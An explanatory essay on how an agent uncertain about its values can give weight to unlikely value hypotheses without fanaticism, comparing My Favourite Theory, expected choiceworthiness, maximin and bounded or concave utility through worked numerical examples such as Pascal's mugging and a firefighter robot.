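# Protecting unlikely value hypotheses while avoiding fanaticism

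## Two demands on an agent that is unsure what is valuable

An agent can know every relevant fact about its options and still not know which is best, because it is unsure what makes anything good or right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and can either eat at a pleasant restaurant or buy four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the nets would do but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. Theologians debated how to act under it in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while their Jesuit opponents allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question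 towards the end of the twentieth century (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*).

A *value hypothesis* is a candidate account of what is good or right. It may be a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. It may also be a utility function, which scores outcomes numerically and might serve as an artificial agent's goal. The agent's *credence* in a hypothesis is the probability it gives that hypothesis.

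### The paperclip case

Suppose an artificial agent has 60% credence that its purpose is to make paperclips and 40% credence that its purpose is to promote human flourishing. It expects no further evidence and can use the whole universe. It could turn everything into paperclips, since that is the more likely purpose. Most people will feel that this is a mistake, and that the agent should save at least part of the universe for flourishing.

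This requirement belongs to a longer list of things one might want from a model of uncertain preferences:

- The agent should not draw conclusions about its values from its own predictable behaviour.
- Only a specific class of events, something like human feedback, should count as evidence about its values.
- In the best case, such evidence should eventually lead the agent to strong conclusions.
- The agent should keep some credence for "none of the above". If the evidence fits none of its hypotheses, it should shut down and send its operators an error log.

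The item about predictable behaviour is meant to stop an agent from becoming certain of its values just by observing one of its own choices. Suppose an agent knows that it maximises expected utility but is unsure which of two utility functions it has. It picks the action that is best according to the likelier one. It then notices what it picked, reasons that an agent with the other utility function would have acted differently, and raises its credence in the likelier function to 1, even though it has learned nothing about what is valuable. Nash bargaining, which treats the hypotheses as parties negotiating over what the agent does, seems to satisfy part of the list.

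### Pascal's mugging

If unlikely values deserve some influence, an agent could let them count for more when more is at stake, but doing so without limit causes trouble. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this most clearly, in a dialogue. (The name comes from a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.) A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal sensibly refuses, and the more the mugger promises, the less Pascal believes him. He thinks there is perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will bring back 100 livres, and a much smaller chance that he will bring back 20,000.

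So the mugger changes his approach. He claims magical powers and asks for Pascal's credence that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion, and the mugger names the reward only after hearing this. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal, who values each extra happy day equally, without limit. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would therefore break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected 100 happy days in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

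The order of the steps matters because once Pascal has fixed a credence for *any* promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to overcome it. The problem arises even though every quantity in the story is finite, and it does not depend on magic. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the magician with a stranger in a pub who wants a pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it. Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, in which a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two consider how far that would help him avoid future muggings.

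Pascal is unsure about facts but knows what he values. The same problem can arise when someone is unsure about values. MacAskill and his co-authors give the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. Doug is 99% confident in utilitarianism, which favours the lie, and has 1% credence in an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible. If "never permissible" means infinitely bad, and Doug weighs badness by probability, then he must not lie, even if his credence in absolutism is only a millionth of 1%. MacAskill and his co-authors find it obvious that Doug should lie. They also expect the best treatment of such cases under factual uncertainty to be the best under moral uncertainty too, which is some reason to take the mugging seriously here.

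### The two demands

Two more terms are needed to say what has gone wrong in these cases. The *choiceworthiness* of an option under a value hypothesis is a number that expresses how strongly the hypothesis favours that option. The *stakes* of a choice between two options, under a hypothesis, are the difference in their choiceworthiness.

The *preservation demand* comes from the paperclip case. If an agent has modest credence in a value hypothesis and expects no more evidence about it, the agent should act differently, in a way that matters, than it would if that credence were zero. The difference should serve what is valuable if the hypothesis is true.

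The *non-domination demand* comes from the mugging. A value hypothesis with very low credence should never dictate the choice against hypotheses that the agent finds far more likely solely because its stakes are high. A rule is *fanatical* if every such hypothesis would dictate the choice once its stakes were raised far enough, with everything else held fixed.

Neither demand has an exact credence threshold. A credence of 40% is surely high enough for the preservation demand to apply and one in 10 quadrillion is surely too low, but people will disagree about 2%.

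The preservation demand also requires different things depending on whether a choice can be divided. The paperclip agent's choice is *divisible* because it can devote some galaxies to one aim and some to another, which gives the less likely hypothesis a share. Doug's choice is *indivisible* because he must either lie or not lie. In a single indivisible choice, some hypothesis may have to lose outright. A hypothesis can affect indivisible choices only by influencing which option the agent picks, or how the agent chooses across many such cases.

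The mugging combines low credence with high stakes, but high stakes are not suspicious in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent who has 49% credence that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and who could benefit a human very slightly by harming those animals massively. Given the stakes, it seems reckless to go ahead just because 51% is more than 49%. A rule that met the non-domination demand by ignoring stakes altogether would get this case wrong.

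Low credence is not a reason to ignore a hypothesis entirely. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jane, who can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She leans towards the view that animal welfare has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so she should order it. It is hard to see why that would change if her credence in the moral value of animal welfare were tiny. The hypothesis would only decide between options she otherwise values equally, so it would not override her other values.

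Both demands concern how the agent acts at a given credence, and neither requires it to keep its credences fixed. If the agent gets good evidence against the flourishing hypothesis, it should lower its 40% credence, and it may then shrink or eliminate the part of the universe set aside for flourishing without violating the preservation demand. It would violate that demand if it gave flourishing nothing while still thinking the hypothesis 40% likely, or if it argued itself out of the 40% by the circular reasoning described earlier.

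Setting the credence of every troublesome hypothesis to zero does not solve fanaticism. On the standard understanding, zero credence means certainty that no evidence could ever change one's mind. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that one can easily imagine such evidence for absolutism, such as all one's intellectual peers coming to accept it after lengthy reflection. The agent therefore has to avoid fanaticism through the rule it uses to turn credences into choices.

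### An example with three hypotheses

The rules are easier to compare in a small example where an agent has 100 units of resources and takes three value hypotheses seriously. Under each hypothesis, only resources spent on that hypothesis's project have any value.

| Value hypothesis | Credence | Value of one unit spent on its project | Value of all 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 100 |
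| B | 39.9% | 1 | 100 |
| C | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the divisible version, the agent can split the 100 units among the projects as it likes, while in the indivisible version it must give all 100 to one project. B tests the preservation demand because it has substantial credence and ordinary stakes. C tests the non-domination demand. It is far more probable than the mugger's story, but the agent still thinks it 600 times less likely than A.

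The figure of 10,000 is meaningful only if there is a common scale on which a unit spent on C's project, if C is true, matters 10,000 times as much as a unit spent on A's project if A is true. A claim of this kind is an *intertheoretic comparison*. It is a large assumption, because many moral theories fix only the ratios between differences in choiceworthiness. Multiplying all of such a theory's numbers by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the theory unchanged. Taken alone, C would be the same hypothesis if the table gave it 1 per unit.

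Philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. MacAskill and colleagues think they are often meaningful. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, doubts this because moral theories typically do not say how to convert one theory's units of value into another's. His example is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by well-being per person. If one unit of average well-being counts the same as one unit of total well-being, the average view will hardly ever affect a choice. Any other conversion rate looks arbitrary. If the sceptics are right, the non-domination demand applies to far fewer cases, because nobody could say that C's stakes are huge compared with A's. The example stipulates a common scale so that every rule has the numbers it needs.

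### Following the likeliest hypothesis

Under the simplest rule, the agent ignores stakes and does what is best according to the hypothesis in which it has most credence. This rule is somewhat disparagingly called *My Favourite Theory*. In Gustafsson's wording, an option is a morally conscientious choice if and only if it is permitted by a theory "such that there is no moral theory in which the agent" has more credence. Many people seem to follow this rule when they call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly.

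In the example, A gets all 100 units in both versions. C's stakes make no difference, so the non-domination demand is met. B gets nothing, even in the divisible version, where it could easily have been given something. B would still get nothing if the credences were 50% for A and 49.9% for B, but would get everything if the two credences were swapped. The paperclip agent, following the same rule, makes only paperclips.

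*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that the rule prescribes consistent choices over time and needs no comparisons between theories, whereas its main rivals either need such comparisons or lead the agent to choose in cycles, like a trader who keeps paying to swap goods and ends up with what he started with. If comparisons between theories are arbitrary, not needing them is a considerable advantage.

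One difficulty is how to count hypotheses. Suppose the agent notices that A is really two hypotheses with 30% credence each, which agree about the 100 units and differ only in some rare situation. B, at 39.9%, is now the most likely hypothesis and gets everything, although the agent has learned nothing about B. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed treating two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different actions.

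MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she splits her credence among 98 versions at 1% each, which give different verdicts only in rare cases. The remaining 2% goes to utilitarianism. The rule requires her to follow utilitarianism, the single most probable theory, even where all 98 versions agree that this is wrong. So a rule that seemed to keep improbable hypotheses from determining what an agent does can make her follow one even when the stakes aren't high. Gustafsson answers that anyone who feels the 98 versions belong together must have in mind some better way of counting theories, which the rule could adopt. That may be right, but the agent would still need to know what that better way is.

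Choosing the option most likely to be right, rather than following the likeliest theory, avoids the counting problem but still leaves B with nothing. It also rules out compromise even when compromise seems obviously sensible. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan is split evenly between the view that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and the view that it has a lot. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Her third option is slightly wrong on both. The third seems like the one to choose, but a rule that always picks the best option according to some hypothesis can't select it.

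The argument that changed Gustafsson's own mind needs no comparison between theories. An agent starts with 50% credence in each of two theories. It knows that a new argument is about to raise one of them, it can't tell which, to 60% and lower the other to 40%. It will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the theory that has gained and 1 on the theory that has lost, and a safe option worth 4 on both. (Gustafsson's proof covers any shift smaller than 25 percentage points.)

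An agent that follows the likeliest theory will take the risky option whatever the news is. If the first theory is true, the news has a 60% chance of favouring it, so the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, against 4 for always playing safe. The calculation for the second theory is identical. Before the news arrives, the agent can therefore see that its plan is worse than an available alternative according to every theory it takes seriously. Gustafsson concludes that we should reject the rule, and he extends the argument to several other rules that avoid intertheoretic comparisons. He finds the expected choiceworthiness rule, which weights each hypothesis's choiceworthiness by its credence and adds up the results, "otherwise compelling". His reservation is that it requires those comparisons.

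## Adding up expected value across hypotheses

To state the expected choiceworthiness rule exactly, write c(h) for the agent's credence in hypothesis h, and CW(a, h) for the choiceworthiness of option a under h. The expected choiceworthiness of a is

EC(a) = c(h₁) × CW(a, h₁) + c(h₂) × CW(a, h₂) + … + c(hₙ) × CW(a, hₙ)

and the agent picks an option with the highest total. (The literature calls this maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC.)

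Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives a simple case. An agent has one third of its credence in Kantian deontology and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, and could avoid a trivial social awkwardness by lying. On the Kantian view, telling the truth scores 10 and lying scores −100. On the utilitarian view, telling the truth scores 1 and lying scores 2. The expected values are 4 for telling the truth and −32 for lying, so the agent tells the truth, whereas My Favourite Theory would have it lie because it thinks utilitarianism twice as likely.

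At ordinary stakes, an improbable hypothesis can be outweighed. MacAskill and colleagues apply the rule to Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. Most people would think it clearly wrong to let a child drown to save that sum, and probably still wrong if the money bought only a one-in-ten chance of a rescue. At one in a hundred, they would be less sure. So giving may matter between 10 and 100 times as much if Singer is right as keeping the money matters if he is wrong. Someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's view should then give, and someone with less than 1% may keep the money.

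### The analogy with uncertainty about facts

The main argument for the rule starts from expected utility theory, the standard account of how to act when unsure about facts. People can be unsure about biology, history or arithmetic, and nobody thinks each subject needs its own theory of choice. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be arbitrary to make an exception for morality.

It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. The same is true of mathematical claims. The thousandth digit of π is not a matter of chance, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7.

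Sophie's case strengthens the point. She is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she shouldn't eat a person, in the morally relevant sense of the word, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a question of fact, or about which attributes make something a person, which is a moral question. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, Sophie might have good reason to spend a lot of effort finding out which kind she has before she orders dinner, which seems bizarre.

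The argument supports treating uncertainty about values the same way as uncertainty about facts, but it doesn't show that simple averaging is right for either. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that if some risk-averse theory turned out to be correct for facts, they would adopt it for values too.

### The firefighter robot

The multiplication that makes the agent in Baker's example tell the truth can also let a hypothesis with 1% credence determine a decision. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a small robot that helps a fire brigade. It has climbed through rubble into a smoke-filled hallway, and the firefighters will need about five minutes to follow. An open door on the right leads to a burning room, where a collapsed person will die unless the robot controls the flames. The robot estimates a 50% chance that four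 residents are behind a closed door on the left, and it has time for only one room.

On a utilitarian view, the robot should go left, because going left would save two people in expectation and going right would save only one. On a deontological view with an absolute obligation to save anyone in immediate danger, it should go right.

| Option | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
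|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right. The rooms differ by 1 point under utilitarianism, which contributes 0.99 to the difference between the totals, and by 9,000 points under deontology, which contributes 90. The decision would change only if the robot's credence in deontology fell below about 1 in 9,000.

How bad this is depends partly on what the credences mean. Szabo and colleagues use them to measure how widely a society supports each theory, and they worry that people won't trust a robot that can ignore a view held by nearly everyone it serves. The severity of the problem also depends on the scores. The 10,000 represents the force of an obligation, and nothing in deontology fixes it at 10,000 rather than 10. If the deontological scores were −10 and −1, the robot would go left. Szabo and colleagues reply that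 extreme scores also arise outside their example. International law forbids torture even to prevent a catastrophe, and utilitarianism can also generate enormous stakes when it counts everyone who might live in the future.

The insect case relies less on stipulation because its large number comes from biology. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. She has read that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at once, which is more than a billion for every human being. If her credence that they are sentient is one in a million, the expected number of sentient insects is still over a thousand per person. So Heiyau devotes nearly all her time, money and energy to relieving insect suffering, though she is almost certain that the work is worthless.

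Whether insects are sentient seems more like a factual question than the robot's dilemma does, but the calculation works the same way in both cases. This is what we would expect if, as Sophie's case suggests, the source of the doubt makes no difference. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Heiyau's behaviour is arguably inappropriate, but they are unsure whether fanaticism is always objectionable, and some philosophers defend accepting it.

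### Both demands fail in the example

In the example with 100 units, the rule multiplies each project's value per unit by the credence in its hypothesis. A unit is worth 0.6 if spent on A's project, 0.399 on B's and 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 on C's.

If we ignore C for now, a split of 60 units to A and 40 to B scores 36 + 15.96 = 51.96, while giving everything to A scores 60. Each unit moved from B to A adds 0.201, so the agent gives B nothing. It would do the same if it had no credence in B, so the rule fails the preservation demand. The paperclip agent likewise makes only paperclips.

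When C is included again, giving everything to C scores 1,000, so the rule gives C all 100 units solely because of its stakes. If a unit spent on C's project were worth less than 600, the rule would still give everything to A. The rule therefore fails the non-domination demand as well. Since each best allocation goes entirely to one project, the results are the same when the agent has to choose a single project.

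Both failures come from linearity. B gets nothing because value is linear in resources. The hundredth unit spent on A's project does as much good as the first, so the best use of one unit is the best use of all of them. The total is also linear in choiceworthiness, which is why C gets everything. If C becomes a thousand times less likely and its stakes become a thousand times higher, its contribution to the total stays the same.

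B does better under this rule over a series of indivisible choices in which the stakes vary. Whenever twice as much is at stake for B as for A, B's weight is 0.798 against A's 0.6, and the agent does what is best according to B. So a substantial minority hypothesis can still matter a good deal over a lifetime of mixed decisions. It has no influence when the agent makes one large choice, as the paperclip agent does, or when the ratio of the stakes never changes.

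### When the rule does spread resources

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider James, who can spend a fixed budget on reducing poverty, improving animal welfare, or both. He is very unsure how to convert units of one kind of good into units of the other. Many people in his position feel strongly inclined to split the money. The rule can justify a split if returns diminish, so that each further pound does less good than the one before. Without diminishing returns, the rule requires giving the whole budget to one cause, unless the two causes tie, in which case every way of dividing it is equally good. Arguably, returns are roughly constant in some cases where people still want to split.

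Diminishing returns can give B a share of the resources when the stakes are ordinary, but they do very little to limit C's share. Suppose the value of each project grows with the square root of the resources spent on it, so that 100 units do only ten times as much good as one. The best allocation between A and B is then about 69 units to A and 31 to B. If C is included, with its first unit worth as much as before, C still gets about 99.5 of the 100 units.

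The prospect of better evidence is another reason not to commit everything at once. Suppose the agent can keep its 100 units until it learns which hypothesis is true. Leaving C aside again, spending everything on A now is worth 60, while waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.399 × 100 = 99.9. The agent should wait, and should be willing to give up as many as about 40 units to get the evidence.

Irreversible losses can then justify spending something on B immediately. If B's project will become impossible unless the agent spends 5 units now, the agent should spend them. Even if those 5 units do no other good, holding the remaining 95 for later is worth about 94.9, while spending everything on A is worth 60.

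C distorts this reasoning too. With C included, waiting is worth 1,099.9 and spending everything on C now is worth 1,000. The agent will still wait if waiting requires no sacrifice, but it will give up only about 9 units to learn the truth, instead of 40. This reasoning also doesn't help the paperclip agent, which expects no further evidence.

### Defining fanaticism

Proving general results about fanaticism requires an exact definition. Szabo and colleagues borrow tools from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. They treat each value hypothesis as a voter and weight its vote by the agent's credence in that hypothesis.

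They begin with domination. Divide the hypotheses into two groups, D and Y. D is a *dominant subset* if two conditions hold:

- The rule ranks the options in the same way whether it uses all the hypotheses or only those in D.
- The rule would rank them differently if it used only those in Y.

When a group drops out, the remaining credences scale up so that they add to 1 again. In the robot's case, deontology alone is a dominant subset.

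Low credence in a dominant subset is not by itself a sign of fanaticism. Suppose the robot divides its credence equally between utilitarianism, with scores of −1 for left and −2 for right, and a milder deontology, with scores of −2 and −1. The two rooms tie. If we add a third theory with credence 0.01 and scores of −1 for left and 0 for right, the totals become −1.495 for left and −1.485 for right, so the robot goes right. The third theory has only broken a tie, much as Jane's slight credence in animal welfare settles her choice between foie gras and risotto. It seems entirely reasonable for the robot to act on it.

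So the definition has to pick out rules that allow such takeovers in every situation. For a number k between 0 and 0.5, a rule is *k-fanatical* if, whatever hypotheses and options one starts with, one can add new hypotheses that have a total credence of at most k and form a dominant subset. A rule is *Pascalian* if it is k-fanatical for every such k, however small. The tie-breaking theory would not take over if utilitarianism had a clear lead, but under a Pascalian rule one could always add some other hypothesis that would.

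The definition leaves open what counts as low credence. It also makes proving that a rule is fanatical a much stronger result than proving that it isn't, because a proof of fanaticism must show that a takeover is possible from every starting point, and a single starting point where takeover is impossible is enough to refute it.

Szabo and colleagues prove that the expected choiceworthiness rule is Pascalian (their Theorem 12). The idea is to construct a hypothesis whose scores cancel out its own low credence:

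1. Start with any hypotheses and options, and pick any credence k for a new hypothesis.
2. List the options in a new order, with something other than the current winner at the top.
3. Let the new hypothesis score the option in position i, counting from the bottom, at i × m/k, where m is a number still to be chosen. After multiplication by the credence k, this adds i × m to that option's total.
4. Make m larger than the biggest difference between any two of the old totals. Each step up the new list now outweighs anything the old hypotheses contribute, so the overall ranking is the new hypothesis's ranking.

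Suppose the robot starts out certain of utilitarianism, under which one room is worth 1 point more than the other. If it then gives a new hypothesis a credence of one in a million, the other room will have the higher expected value as long as it is worth at least a million points more under that hypothesis.

Theorem 13 establishes the same result for *maximin*, a rule that ignores credences altogether. Maximin looks up the lowest score each option gets from any hypothesis and picks the option whose lowest score is highest. The robot compares −10,000 for the left room with −1,000 for the right, and goes right. To take over a maximin agent, a new hypothesis need only score every option below all the existing scores and put the current winner last. Every minimum then comes from the new hypothesis, so it fixes the whole ranking. (The published proof mistakenly singles out the worst option at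 the step where it needs the current winner, but the argument works once one corrects this.)

Maximin is sensitive only to pessimistic hypotheses. If the robot's deontology gave the two rooms scores of 1,000 and 2,000, it would not affect maximin's choice, and the robot would enter the left room, as utilitarianism recommends. So a rule can be Pascalian without multiplying anything by a credence. Both proofs allow the new hypothesis to use numbers as extreme as it needs. Szabo and colleagues propose a trimmed mean or a median, either of which limits the effect of extreme scores.

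### Whose problem is it?

Infinite stakes seem to be an even bigger problem. Doug, who could save ten lives with a lie, has some credence in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. He should presumably also have some credence in a view on which failing to save those lives is infinitely wrong, so each of his options has some probability of being infinitely bad. More generally, an agent will have some tiny credence that any given option is infinitely right and some that it is infinitely wrong, and the sum of positive and negative infinity is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this "simply breaks MEC", since the rule could then never recommend anything.

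Their main reply is that decision theory already has this problem, so they expect the remedy to come from there. One shouldn't give zero probability to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers, or to future science producing astronomical amounts of good. Expected utility theory has trouble with those possibilities too, and nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution.

They also question the scale on which absolutism's stakes look infinite. Doug's problem arises if saving a life matters equally under absolutism and utilitarianism. Suppose instead that not lying matters equally under both. Under utilitarianism, saving ten people matters far more than avoiding one lie, so it now outweighs absolutism's objection to lying. Doug should have some credence in both ways of comparing the theories. In the worked example, he should lie if his credence in this rescaled utilitarianism is at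 least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

That gives the right answer in Doug's case, but it is uncomfortable that the answer depends only on two hypotheses with overriding stakes. The ordinary version of utilitarianism has no influence, even though Doug may have nearly all his credence in it.

### Can the rule borrow a remedy?

Baker thinks the appeal to decision theory is open to serious doubt, because the remedies on offer there don't carry over easily. (He argues separately against rescaling all hypotheses to an equal spread.)

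One proposal is that a rational person's utility function must have a ceiling and a floor, so that no mugger can offer Pascal enough to make a tiny probability worthwhile. But a moral hypothesis comes with its own account of how value adds up. Under total utilitarianism, each extra happy person adds as much value as the last, without limit. Baker cites the philosopher Bradley Monton, who points out that one can always imagine a decision helping more orphans, whose well-being matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. Putting a ceiling on total utilitarianism creates a different hypothesis, and an agent who gives the original any credence still has to include it in the sum.

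One proposed remedy for infinite stakes is to choose whatever gives the best chance of an infinite gain over an infinite loss. An agent following this rule would give up a guaranteed, astronomically large but finite good and accept near-certain, enormous suffering for a minutely better chance at infinity. Another proposal uses surreal numbers, which extend ordinary arithmetic so that infinite quantities can be compared and subtracted. The totals are then well defined, so the agent is no longer paralysed. But any ordinary fraction of an infinite quantity still exceeds every finite one, so the hypothesis with infinite stakes again determines the choice.

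The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion gives less weight to improbable gains. In one version, the agent starts from the worst outcome and weights each improvement by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. A coin toss for 10 units of utility or nothing is then worth 2.5 instead of 5. This version does rather well with A, B and C. Dividing the resources equally between A and B yields 50 unless C is true, and scores 0.999² × 50, or about 49.9. Giving everything to A scores 0.6² × 100 = 36, and giving everything to C scores only 0.001² × 1,000,000 = 1. So B gets about half of the resources and C almost nothing. But if a unit spent on C's project were worth more than about 500,000, everything would go to C again. Squaring a positive probability never makes it zero, so high enough stakes can still outweigh it. A version that rounded tiny probabilities down to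 zero would treat a near-certain penny combined with a tiny chance of doom as a sure gain.

Leaving out whatever the agent knows to be false might deal with Pascal's mugger, since most people would say they know he has no magical powers, but Baker replies that we don't have the same kind of knowledge that absolutism is false or that the far future doesn't matter enormously. Amplified theories are even harder to exclude. MacAskill and colleagues themselves hold that for any moral theory, there is another with the same verdicts and structure on which everything matters k times as much. We can't use the usual kinds of examples or arguments to tell the two apart. If an agent's credence in these versions only halves each time the stakes double, every doubling adds the same amount to the total expected value, which grows without limit.

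The remedy Baker takes most seriously leaves the hypotheses unchanged but has the agent convert choiceworthiness into a bounded utility and maximise its expected value. He illustrates this with the function U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100), which stays close to x when x is small and never exceeds 100.

| Option | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | Fanatical theory (credence 0.00001) | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected utility |
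|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 5 | about 10 | about 9.97 |
| Q | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 | about 5 |

The agent now correctly chooses P, and would do so even if the million were infinite. But the ceiling also hides differences that should matter. Suppose a theory with 49% credence scores option A at 100,000 and option B at zero, while a theory with 51% credence scores A at zero and B at 10,000. Intuitively, the agent should choose A, because the credences are close and the first theory's stakes are larger. After the conversion, both nonzero scores are practically 100, so the agent chooses B, the option favored by the theory with 51% credence.

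Baker's other objection applies only to moral uncertainty. Someone who takes that uncertainty seriously should also be unsure how cautious to be about it, and so should have some credence in the unbounded rule. The choice between P and Q matters only modestly under the bounded rule, but under the unbounded rule it matters more as the fanatical theory's stakes grow, and infinitely if they are infinite. If the agent weighs the two rules by credence and stakes, fanaticism returns in the choice between rules. The agent could instead act on the correct rule, whatever its credence in that rule. Baker leaves open whether a supporter of the bounded rule has a good reason to do this, given that the project began by rejecting the advice to simply act on the correct moral theory.

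If this objection works, it is hard to limit it to bounded utility. An agent that used trimming, voting or bargaining, but still had a little credence in the expected choiceworthiness rule, would face the same choice between rules.

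## Bounded and capped utility

Baker's bounded function, which leaves the hypotheses themselves unchanged, is only one way to make high stakes count for less. Four devices are easy to confuse, and they have quite different effects:

- A *hard cap* counts the value under each hypothesis in full up to some limit and ignores anything above it.
- A *smooth bounded function* counts each further bit of value for less than the one before and approaches a limit that it never reaches.
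- A *concave function with no limit*, such as the square root, also counts each further bit for less, but enough value can still push it as high as one likes.
- A *bound on overall utility* requires only that the agent's utility for every outcome, whichever hypothesis is true, lies between two fixed numbers.

### The example under three curves

If each hypothesis is capped at 100, C's project reaches the cap after 0.01 of a unit, because 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. This adds 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 to the weighted total, whereas spending the same 0.01 on A would add only 0.006, so the agent spends it on C. The other 99.99 units go to A. B gets nothing because value below the cap is linear.

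One smooth bounded function is u/(u + 10), where u is the value under a hypothesis. It equals one half when u is 10 and approaches 1 as u grows. If projects A, B and C receive a, b and c units of resources, a tiny extra amount adds 6/(a + 10)² per unit to the total if spent on A, 3.99/(b + 10)² on B and 0.000001/(c + 0.001)² on C. The agent maximizes the total by making these rates equal, which means giving A about 56.1 units, B 43.9 and C 0.03.

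Under the square root, a unit of C's project counts for √10,000 = 100 instead of 10,000. The best shares are then proportional to 0.6², 0.399² and (0.001 × 100)², which gives about 68 units to A, 30 to B and 2 to C. (When returns diminished with the square root in the earlier example, C got 99.5 units, because the curve applied to resources and left C's first unit worth 10,000.)

| Curve applied to value | Units to A | Units to B | Units to C | Units to C if one unit is worth 10⁸ |
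|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Cap at 100 | 99.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| u/(u + 10) | 56.1 | 43.9 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| √u | 68.0 | 30.1 | 1.9 | 99.5 |

So concavity protects B, and boundedness restrains C. The cap restrains C but does nothing for B, while the square root protects B only until C's stakes rise far enough. (The logarithm is a special case: it has no limit, but in divisible choices it gives each hypothesis a share equal to its credence, whatever the stakes.)

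Under the two bounded curves, when the stakes are higher, less of C's project is needed to bring C's utility close to its limit. If a unit of the project becomes worth 10,000 times more, a hundredth as much of it brings C's utility even closer to the limit than before. C's share is largest at moderate stakes. With u/(u + 10), it peaks at about 0.18 of a unit when a unit of C's project is worth around 55, then falls.

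A bound on overall utility does none of this by itself. In this example, utility is already bounded, since no allocation is worth more than 1,000,000 under any hypothesis, and the unmodified rule still gives everything to C. Applying a bounded increasing function to the final total would not help either, because the option with the highest total would still rank first. A bound does limit each hypothesis's influence. If utilities run from 0 to 1, a hypothesis with 0.1% credence can change the difference between two options by at most 0.001. This restrains C as long as the other hypotheses usually make a bigger difference than that.

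In the indivisible version, u/(u + 10) gives a score of 0.545 for spending everything on A, 0.363 for B and just under 0.001 for C, so A wins. Raising C's stakes can't lift its score above 0.001, so C doesn't affect the choice here and could do so only in a near-tie. Under the square root, A also wins at first, but C wins once a unit of its project is worth more than 360,000.

### Linear and diminishing returns

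Concavity protects B, but that doesn't show the agent's utility *should* be concave. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) argues that whether to hedge depends on what we know about the values. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it hard.

He imagines a robot that can move between a left, a centre and a right square. It has 50.1% credence in a reward function that gives 1 point for each turn in the left square and 49.9% credence in one that gives 1 point for each turn in the right square. It can't learn anything more. To maximise expected reward, it goes left and stays there forever.

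Before the credences are known, supporters of either function should prefer that the robot follow whichever one it later finds likelier, even though this looks like a terrible way to treat a hypothesis with 49.9% credence. Suppose someone cares only about the right square and doesn't yet know which function the robot will think likelier. If both are equally likely to come out ahead, this policy gives the right square a 50% chance of getting every turn. A robot that shuttled back and forth would spend half its turns in the centre and only a quarter in the right square.

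The argument loses its force if one function was always going to get the lower credence. Armstrong thinks this is typical. The reward function we'd want is probably complicated, and a learning process that favours simple hypotheses will give it too little probability or leave it out.

It also depends on linear returns. Armstrong considers returns that diminish very slowly, so that after n turns in a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log(n) + 1) instead of 1. If the robot also discounts the future a little, its best policy is to visit both squares infinitely often, whatever positive credences it starts with.

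A robot can visit the less likely square infinitely often and still visit it very rarely. If we ignore travel time and use natural logarithms, a robot with credences of 60% and 40% will have spent about 1,650 turns in the likelier square by the time it has spent 100 in the other. By the time it has spent 10,000 turns in the less likely square, that square's share of all turns has fallen to about 0.6%. So a curve this gentle arguably fails the preservation demand, which requires a difference that matters.

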